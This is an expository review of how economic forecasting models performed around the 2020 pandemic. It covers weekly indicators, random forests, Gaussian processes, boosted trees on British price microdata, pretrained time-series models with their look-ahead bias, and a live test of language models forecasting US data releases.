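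The model with a time-varying mean did worst, especially when forecasting a year ahead. Its forecast is the latest estimate of the mean, which fell during the collapse of spring 2020, so its forecasts still reflected the slump a year later.

Judgement also introduces errors. Some forecasters stay too close to their old view, overreact to news or copy the Federal Reserve, according to Cook and colleagues, who recommend watching several models and averaging their forecasts.

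### Faster data

Official statistics arrive weeks late, so in 2020 many forecasters turned to daily and weekly data. More recent data help only if their relation to the variable being forecast hasn't changed. By the end of June 2020, Schorfheide and Song's VAR included most of the quarter's monthly figures. Ho compares its forecasts for that quarter with the outcomes. The model forecast that GDP would be 12% below its late-2019 level, and it turned out 10% below. The model forecast that investment would be 22% below, but it was only 9% below, above the top of the model's forecast bands. Firms cut investment less when they expect a slump to be short, so the monthly data were misleading.

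In *Business forecasting during the pandemic*, O'Trakoun (2022) tested whether weekly data improve forecasts of US car sales. He added the New York Fed's Weekly Economic Index to a "direct" autoregression, which has a separate equation for each horizon. An "iterated" model instead forecasts one month ahead and feeds the result back in to forecast the next month. The index combines ten daily and weekly series, such as retail sales, unemployment claims and electricity output. The table shows the average absolute errors from February 2020, as a percentage of sales.

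| Months ahead | Iterated ARIMA | Direct autoregression | Direct, with weekly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 | 14.8 | 15.2 |
| 3 | 21.2 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| 6 | 25.5 | 19.8 | 27.8 |
| 12 | 20.9 | 17.0 | 20.2 |

The weekly index made the direct forecasts worse at all twelve horizons. For the production of computers and similar equipment from 2019 to early 2022, it improved forecasts at most horizons up to five months but doubled the error at twelve months. Direct forecasts without the index were more accurate than iterated ones beyond a few months, perhaps because iteration compounds any error in the coefficients.

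This is weak evidence against fast data. The index starts in 2008, so the models that used it had a much shorter history than the others. O'Trakoun also gave every model the current month's final figures for all its other series, which a real forecaster would not have had for weeks. That removes the main advantage of weekly data, their early arrival. Car sales also depended heavily on a shortage of semiconductors, which an index of general activity does not measure.

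Data chosen for the particular crisis may be more useful. *COVID-19 outbreak and beyond* (Kaufmann, 2020) used the number of Swiss employees on short-time work, a subsidy scheme similar to Britain's furlough. Unexpected changes in this number explained an additional 24% of the variation in GDP growth, and the model tracked the fall in output during the financial crisis quite precisely. A later retrospective on these data, also titled *Covid-19 outbreak and beyond*, describes other Swiss indicators, including one based on electricity use that dropped sharply on 13 March 2020.

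Using data up to April 2020, Kaufmann's model forecast that Swiss GDP would fall by 5.7% over two quarters and then stay 4% lower in the long run. It assigned only a small probability to a full recovery in 2021, but GDP regained its pre-crisis level that year.

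## Machine learning and pretrained models

Most of the models described so far are linear. If a fall of 1 point lowers the next forecast by half a point, a fall of 20 points lowers it by 10. Machine learning models can learn that large shocks have different effects from small ones. But their training data contained nothing like April 2020, so their forecasts depended on how each type of model extrapolates.

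### Forecasting outside past experience

A regression tree sorts past months into groups, or "leaves", with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether output fell by more than 2% in the latest month. Its forecast is the average outcome in the leaf to which the current month belongs:

$$\hat y_{t+h} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} c_m\, \mathbf{1}\{x_t \in R_m\}$$

Here $x_t$ contains the predictors, $R_m$ is one of the $M$ leaves and $c_m$ is the average outcome in that leaf. A random forest averages hundreds of such trees, each grown on a random part of the data. An average cannot lie outside the range of the values averaged, so a forest cannot forecast an outcome worse than the worst in its sample.

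Suppose growth has never been below −3, and months with growth below −2 were followed by growth of −1 on average. After a fall of 20, the forest forecasts −1, just as it would after a fall of 2.5. A linear model with a slope of 0.5 forecasts −10. The forest is closer if growth rebounds, and the linear model if the slump continues. The forest cannot forecast values outside the range of the variable it was trained to forecast. If that variable is the monthly change in unemployment, its forecasts can add up to a record level of unemployment, but it cannot forecast a record monthly rise.

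Philippe Goulet Coulombe's "macroeconomic random forest" removes the limit by putting a small linear model in each leaf:

$$y_t = X_t\beta_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \beta_t = \mathcal{F}(S_t)$$

$X_t$ contains a few predictors, such as the last two values of the series, and the forest $\mathcal{F}$ uses a large set of indicators $S_t$ to estimate their coefficients. If growth was more persistent in past recessions, with a slope of 0.8, the forecast after a fall of 20 is −16. A plain forest is the special case in which $X_t$ contains only a constant.

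Neural networks can also forecast values outside the past range. Networks built from the usual components become linear far from the data, so their forecasts there depend heavily on the slope they learned at the edge of the sample.

Kernel ridge regression builds its forecast from past outcomes, weighted by how similar each past month's predictors $x'$ are to today's $x$. Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović (2021), in *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?*, count it among the methods that can extrapolate. That is true in principle, but they measure similarity by

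$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is close to zero for every past month if today resembles none of them. The forecast then also goes to zero, or to the average if the modeller has subtracted it first. For a growth rate, zero simply means no change.

### Britain in 2020

Goulet Coulombe and his co-authors tested these methods on twelve British series, using 112 monthly British indicators and 19 American ones as predictors. Their data start in 1998. They re-estimated every model each month from 2008 and forecast one to three months ahead.

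The table gives each method's one-month-ahead MSFE divided by that of an AR model. "Lags" and "lags and factors" are macroeconomic random forests that differ in the predictors used in each leaf.

| Series | Period | No change | Ridge | Random forest | Lags | Lags and factors | Kernel ridge | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 2011–2020 | 1.40 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
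| Unemployment | 2011–2020 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Hours worked | 2011–2020 | 1.49 | 1.71 | 1.36 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 1.50 | 1.05 |
| Industrial production | 2011–2020 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 1.55 | 1.43 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Retail sales | 2011–2020 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.75 | 1.90 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Consumer prices | 2020 | 0.68 | 1.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Housing costs | 2020 | 2.16 | 58.87 | 9.84 | 0.75 | 44.57 | 1.62 | 8.11 |
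| Consumer credit | 2020 | 0.99 | 1.41 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 1.26 | 1.21 | 0.78 |
| House purchase approvals | 2020 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Producer prices | 2020 | 1.18 | 3.00 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 2.02 | 1.10 | 1.62 |

The paper repeats the figures for the first five series under 2020 alone, evidently by mistake. It also uses the same significance marks for every period, so the marks are unreliable. But 2020 clearly drives the results for hours, production and retail sales. Without that year, every ratio in those three rows lies between 0.95 and 1.22.

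Goulet Coulombe and colleagues conclude that nonlinear methods able to extrapolate had an edge in the pandemic. The results for hours worked support this. When hours collapsed, only the forests with a linear part beat the AR, because they reacted faster to the first shock. The official figures are three-month averages, so one month's collapse also lowers the next two figures, which probably helped a model that predicted more persistence in a recession. But three months ahead, the same models' MSFEs were 1.4 to 4.7 times the AR's.

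The results for production and retail sales are evidence against the conclusion. For both series, the forests with a linear part did much worse than the AR, while a forecast of no change did much better. Both series fell and rebounded quickly, so models that expected the fall to persist were badly wrong. Kernel ridge regression scored within 0.01 of the no-change forecast for hours, production and retail sales, as expected, because its forecasts shrink to zero in months unlike those in its training data.

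The plain forest did well on employment and unemployment because the furlough scheme kept both nearly flat. The best forecasts two and three months ahead came from a forest whose inputs also included moving averages of the predictors. Its MSFE for unemployment three months ahead was 16% below the AR's. Ridge regression with the same inputs had forecast employment very well before the pandemic, with an MSFE three months ahead that was 26% below the AR's over 2008 to 2019. In 2020 it forecast a collapse in employment that did not happen, and its MSFE over 2011 to 2020 was 90% above the AR's.

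The worst failures were in housing costs. The training data contained only one recession, in 2008–09, when housing costs fell along with output, so most models forecast another large fall in 2020. The forest with only lags in its leaves avoided this error one month ahead because its linear part used only past housing costs. Ridge regression's ratio of 59 exaggerates how bad its forecasts were. The published ratios imply that 2020 contributed only about 0.5% of the AR's total squared error since 2008, so even moderate errors in 2020 would produce a large ratio.

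Each result for 2020 covers at most eleven months, and no method did well on everything. A model trained on a single recession could not have learned that housing costs need not follow output this time, though an economist could have judged this in advance.

### Nonparametric models of US inflation

Clark, Huber and colleagues (2022) used a similar idea, the Gaussian process, in *Forecasting US Inflation Using Bayesian Nonparametric Models*. A Gaussian process assumes only that similar predictor values lead to similar inflation, and measures similarity with the same kind of kernel as above. They compared it with a linear model and a benchmark known to be hard to beat, a slowly moving inflation trend with stochastic volatility.

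The data are quarterly and end in the third quarter of 2021. The table gives mean squared forecast errors relative to the benchmark for models that also have stochastic volatility.

| Predictors | Model | 1 quarter, 1980–2021 | 1 quarter, 2020–21 | 4 quarters, 1980–2021 | 4 quarters, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past inflation | Linear | 1.23 | 0.95 | 1.25 | 1.52 |
| Past inflation | Gaussian process | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
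| 29 variables | Linear | 1.07 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1.11 |
| 29 variables | Gaussian process | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 169 variables | Linear | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 169 variables | Gaussian process | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.62 |

Over the long sample, the Gaussian process with 29 variables was 6% better than the benchmark one quarter ahead and 13% better four quarters ahead. During the pandemic, its advantage four quarters ahead grew to 33%, while the linear model with the same variables did worse than the benchmark. Adding another 140 variables did not reliably help.

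The gain came from allowing a nonlinear relation between inflation and its predictors. Clark and his co-authors also tried modelling the errors with a mixture of many normal distributions, which can be skewed or fat-tailed, but this made little difference. A version that pulled the Gaussian process towards a linear model lost the benefit in some cases. With only past inflation as a predictor, this version's relative MSFE a year ahead in 2020–21 was 1.56, about as bad as the linear model's.

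The pandemic sample has seven quarters, but because the year-ahead outcomes overlap, it amounts to about two independent observations. The sample also ends before inflation peaked.

Clark and colleagues then scored individual quantiles with pinball loss. Over the whole period, the Gaussian process's one-quarter-ahead forecasts were 10% to 20% better than the benchmark's for the risk of very low inflation, but 10% to 20% worse for very high inflation. Its year-ahead forecasts were up to 40% worse for high inflation. They suggest that the long period of low and stable inflation gave the models little to learn from. From 2011 to 2021 the pattern reversed, and the version with 169 variables and stochastic volatility beat the benchmark by up to 44% at the high end.

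### Forecasting inflation from individual prices

A more recent study, *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole inflation surge. It forecasts British inflation from the roughly 90,000 individual prices that the statistics office collects each month. Single prices cannot serve as predictors because products keep entering and leaving the shops, so the study uses 11 statistics for each of 11 spending categories: the share of prices that had not changed, and the mean and nine deciles of the changes in the others. With 12 months of each statistic, this makes 11 × 11 × 12 = 1,452 predictors.

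The forecasts come from boosted trees, a method that adds up the predictions of many trees, each fitted to the errors of the previous ones. To keep up with changes in the economy, Chen and her co-authors trained the trees on only the latest 120 months and chose their settings each month based on the errors over the latest 48 months. They did the same for two comparison models, a univariate model that uses only past inflation and boosted trees with 36 macroeconomic series.

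The table gives the mean absolute errors for monthly inflation, in percentage points.

| Months ahead | Univariate, 2015–19 | Microdata, 2015–19 | Macro data, 2015–19 | Univariate, 2020–24 | Microdata, 2020–24 | Macro data, 2020–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.185 | 0.171 | 0.392 | 0.358 | 0.361 |
| 6 | 0.150 | 0.180 | 0.168 | 0.427 | 0.340 | 0.422 |
| 12 | 0.156 | 0.176 | 0.188 | 0.424 | 0.416 | 0.466 |
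| 18 | 0.169 | 0.201 | 0.187 | 0.474 | 0.470 | 0.430 |
| 24 | 0.178 | 0.227 | 0.191 | 0.581 | 0.427 | 0.411 |

The microdata forecast was worse than the univariate one at all 24 horizons before 2020, but better at 23 of them after 2020, by up to 39%. The ranking changed because the microdata forecast's errors roughly doubled while the univariate model's roughly tripled.

Neither model predicted the rise in inflation in 2021 and 2022. The microdata model's advantage at the twelve-month horizon came in 2023 and 2024, when it predicted a gradual fall in inflation while the univariate model predicted that inflation would stay high.

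Chen and colleagues explain the reversal with the theory of price setting. Aggregate data contain nearly everything that matters for future inflation after small shocks, but firms respond nonlinearly to large ones, so inflation then also depends on how far individual prices are from the levels firms want. Shocks to particular products or supply chains may also appear in individual prices before they appear in aggregate data.

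Part of the advantage probably arose simply because trees cannot predict inflation outside the range of their training data and tend to predict a return to typical values, which was right in 2023. The macro forecast, which uses the same kind of trees without microdata, was slightly more accurate than the microdata forecast at 22 to 24 months. At two to six months, however, the microdata forecast was clearly better, so individual prices did contain additional information.

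Chen and her co-authors also measured which predictors helped. Indicators for the calendar month, combined with the price data, contributed the most, followed by the large price increases. The share of unchanged prices contributed nothing, although it is central to many theories of price setting.

A forecaster in 2019 would have had good reason to reject the microdata model. Chen and her co-authors therefore combine all three forecasts with an algorithm called Fixed Share, which updates each forecast's weight $v_k$ whenever a new error $e_k$ becomes known:

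$$v_k^{\text{new}} \propto \left[(1-\alpha)\,v_k^{\text{old}} + \frac{\alpha}{K}\right] e^{-\eta |e_k|}$$

With $K = 3$ forecasts, they set $\eta = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.02$. The exponential term shifts weight towards forecasts with small errors. The term $\alpha/K$ gives every forecast a little weight each month, so one that has done poorly can regain weight if the economy changes. If one forecast misses by 0.3 points every month and the other two by 0.5, the first forecast's weight rises from 33% to 62% in a year, ignoring the $\alpha$ term.

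The combined forecast was 1.2% worse than the univariate one on average in 2015 to 2019, but 16% better in 2020 to 2024. Most of this gain came from combining the univariate and macro forecasts. Adding the microdata significantly lowered the error after 2020, by a further 2.9%, but made no statistically significant difference before. Putting all the predictors into one set of boosted trees worked less well, especially before 2020.

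The algorithm adapts slowly at long horizons because the error of a 24-month forecast becomes known only after two years. At the six-month horizon, the average weight on the microdata rose from 21% before 2020 to 41% afterwards. The weight fell slightly at the longest horizons, although the microdata forecast's advantage over the univariate model was largest there.

To decide whether to include the microdata forecast in the combination, Chen and her co-authors developed a "scan test". The fluctuation test uses windows of one fixed length, but the scan test searches every period of 6 to 12 months at all 24 horizons, and adjusts the critical value for the 34,776 pairs of period and horizon it covers. By this test, the microdata forecast beat the univariate one at least some of the time (p = 0.041). Over the full sample from 2007 to 2024, the improvement was not significant at any horizon (p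 = 0.152).

### Models pretrained on other series

The models above all learn from the history of the economy they forecast, but a time series foundation model learns mostly from other data. Its developers collect a huge number of series on subjects such as electricity use, traffic, web visits and sales. They rescale each series, convert it into "tokens" (rounded values or short blocks of consecutive values), and train a neural network to predict what comes next. This design comes from language models, which predict the next word.

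To forecast unemployment, the user supplies its past values and the model continues the series:

$$(\hat y_{T+1}, \dots, \hat y_{T+h}) = f_{\hat\theta}(y_1, \dots, y_T)$$

A pretrained model's weights $\hat\theta$ were fixed in training, so the user does not estimate anything. An extreme month therefore cannot distort the weights, which was one of the problems in 2020. But the month is still part of the input, so it can give the forecast a bad starting point.

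Despite its title, *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* compares six of these number-based models with econometric models, on 120 monthly US series from 1985 to 2019. Of the six, only Amazon's Chronos, Salesforce's Moirai and Google's TimesFM regularly beat a one-lag AR. The table shows each model's RMSE relative to the AR's, for the median series and for the model's worst series. It includes newer versions of Chronos and Moirai.

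| Model | Median, 1 month | Worst, 1 month | Median, 12 months | Worst, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 0.983 | 1.158 | 0.999 | 1.162 |
| Factor model | 0.965 | 1.103 | 0.999 | 1.125 |
| TimesFM | 1.014 | 1.482 | 1.001 | 1.440 |
| Moirai | 0.999 | 1.436 | 1.001 | 1.324 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.968 | 1.068 | 0.995 | 1.189 |
| Chronos | 0.961 | 1.086 | 0.993 | 1.083 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.945 | 1.101 | 0.979 | 1.102 |

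The medians differ little, but the study describes the pretrained models as less reliable than the econometric ones, and some of the pretrained models produced absurd forecasts. Lag-Llama, one of the weaker models, had an RMSE seven times the AR's for one series. Chronos was an exception, and its worst result was better than the Bayesian VAR's at both horizons.

Interest and exchange rates were the hardest group to forecast. For the typical series in this group, TimesFM and Moirai did worse than the AR at every horizon, while Chronos roughly matched it. The best result was for housing a year ahead, where TimesFM's median RMSE was 45% below the AR's, largely because it predicted the housing collapse of 2007 to 2009.

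The study also combines the two approaches by using a pretrained model to forecast the errors of a Bayesian VAR, which works like a more elaborate intercept correction. One month ahead, the worst relative RMSE for any series was 1.48 with TimesFM and 1.15 with the combination. The combination's median was 0.980, slightly better than either model alone. The improvement was smaller at longer horizons, where the VAR and the pretrained models tended to forecast the same series poorly.

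### Look-ahead bias

TimesFM was trained many years after 2009, so its success with the housing collapse may have come from training data that included the collapse or its effects. This look-ahead bias affects any test of a pretrained model on events before its training ended.

The problem is acute for the pandemic. If a model's training data include US unemployment, a user who enters 3.5, 4.4 and 14.7 may get back the rates that actually followed in the summer of 2020. Removing that one series would not be enough, because many others from the same months show the same collapse and rebound. The training data have no dates attached, so a researcher cannot easily retrain the model on data up to a chosen month, and retraining would usually be too expensive anyway.

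Several of the pretrained models in the comparison, including Moirai, had been trained on a large part of the database used to test them. The study finds that pretrained models did relatively better from 2020 to 2022, but warns that their training data included the pandemic. It still treats this performance as a sign that they may handle structural breaks well. The evidence does not support that conclusion, because a model trained on data from a break does not need to adapt to it.

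To test how much hindsight could matter, the study gave the econometric models the same advantage. It estimated the Bayesian VAR and the factor model on all the data up to 2022 and then "forecast" 1985 to 2019 again. Both now beat the AR on most series and horizons and were clearly better than the pretrained models.

The experiment shows that hindsight can easily improve forecasts by more than the differences in the table, but it doesn't measure how much the pretrained models gained from hindsight. A VAR with 120 series and six lags has 721 coefficients per equation, so it can fit a lot of the noise in the years it is later tested on. A pretrained model is trained on a vast number of unrelated series and may retain much less about any one of them.

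Look-ahead bias also complicates comparisons between old and new versions of a model. The study attributes the better results of Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.0 to real progress, but their developers trained them later, possibly on more of the test data. TabPFN avoids this problem because its training data are artificial, but its results after the pandemic were mixed.

### Live tests of language models

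Chatbots and other language models trained on text have an even greater advantage in tests on past data, because news reports repeat figures such as GDP and inflation many times. The only completely safe test is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected such forecasts for six months from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

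Every hour, each language model searched the web and estimated the next official figure for 16 US indicators, including GDP, inflation, payrolls and housing starts. The estimates began in the last week of the month or quarter they covered and stopped when the official figure came out. As a check, Zhao and her co-authors let the models continue for five days after publication, and the estimates jumped to the published figures. Testing the models only after publication would therefore have measured how well they could look up those figures.

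The main comparison is with the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of professional economists in the final week before publication. To combine indicators with different units, the test weights each one by its effect on share prices. For indicator $i$, the surprise $S_i$ is the official figure minus the consensus, divided by its usual size. A regression on past data gives the effect $\beta_i$ of a surprise on the S&P 500 in the minutes around publication:

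$$r = \beta_i S_i + u$$

Each language model's estimate implies its own surprise relative to the consensus, and thus a predicted share price movement $\hat r_i$. The score compares the errors of these predictions with those of the consensus, which always implies a movement of zero:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum r_i^2 - \sum (r_i - \hat r_i)^2}{\sum r_i^2 + \sum (r_i - \hat r_i)^2}$$

If shares rise by 0.2% and the model's estimate implied a rise of 0.1%, the score for that release is 0.6. If the estimate implied a fall of 0.1%, the score is −0.38. A score of zero matches the consensus.

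GPT-5, the best of the four, tied with the consensus overall, though results varied widely between indicators. In a second test, which simulated hourly bets on a prediction market, several of the models were competitive with the Federal Reserve banks' estimates of GDP and unemployment. Zhao and colleagues looked for signs that the language models had copied the consensus or the Federal Reserve's estimates, and found none.

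A tie on this score is weak evidence that the forecasts were equally good, because share prices move for many other reasons. If surprises explain 10% of the variation in returns, even a forecaster who knew every official figure in advance would score only 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05.

The pandemic can distort this test too, through the estimates of $\beta_i$. Suppose 240 ordinary releases imply an effect of 0.10% per unit of surprise. Then one release in 2020 brings a surprise 20 times the usual size, and shares rise by only 0.4%. That release counts as much as 400 ordinary ones and lowers the estimated effect to 0.05%, which halves the movement used to score forecasts of any later surprise. Zhao and her co-authors therefore also estimated the effects without the pandemic period and scored the same forecasts again. This checks the scoring rule, since the live design already prevents the answers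 from leaking into the language models' forecasts.

Nothing like the spring of 2020 happened during the six months of the test, so it cannot show how well language models would forecast in a collapse. They could at least have used news of lockdowns and temporary layoffs, which gave professional forecasters their advantage over the VAR in May 2020. The test also covers only figures for the current or latest period, whereas the most damaging errors of 2021 were in forecasts of inflation a year ahead.
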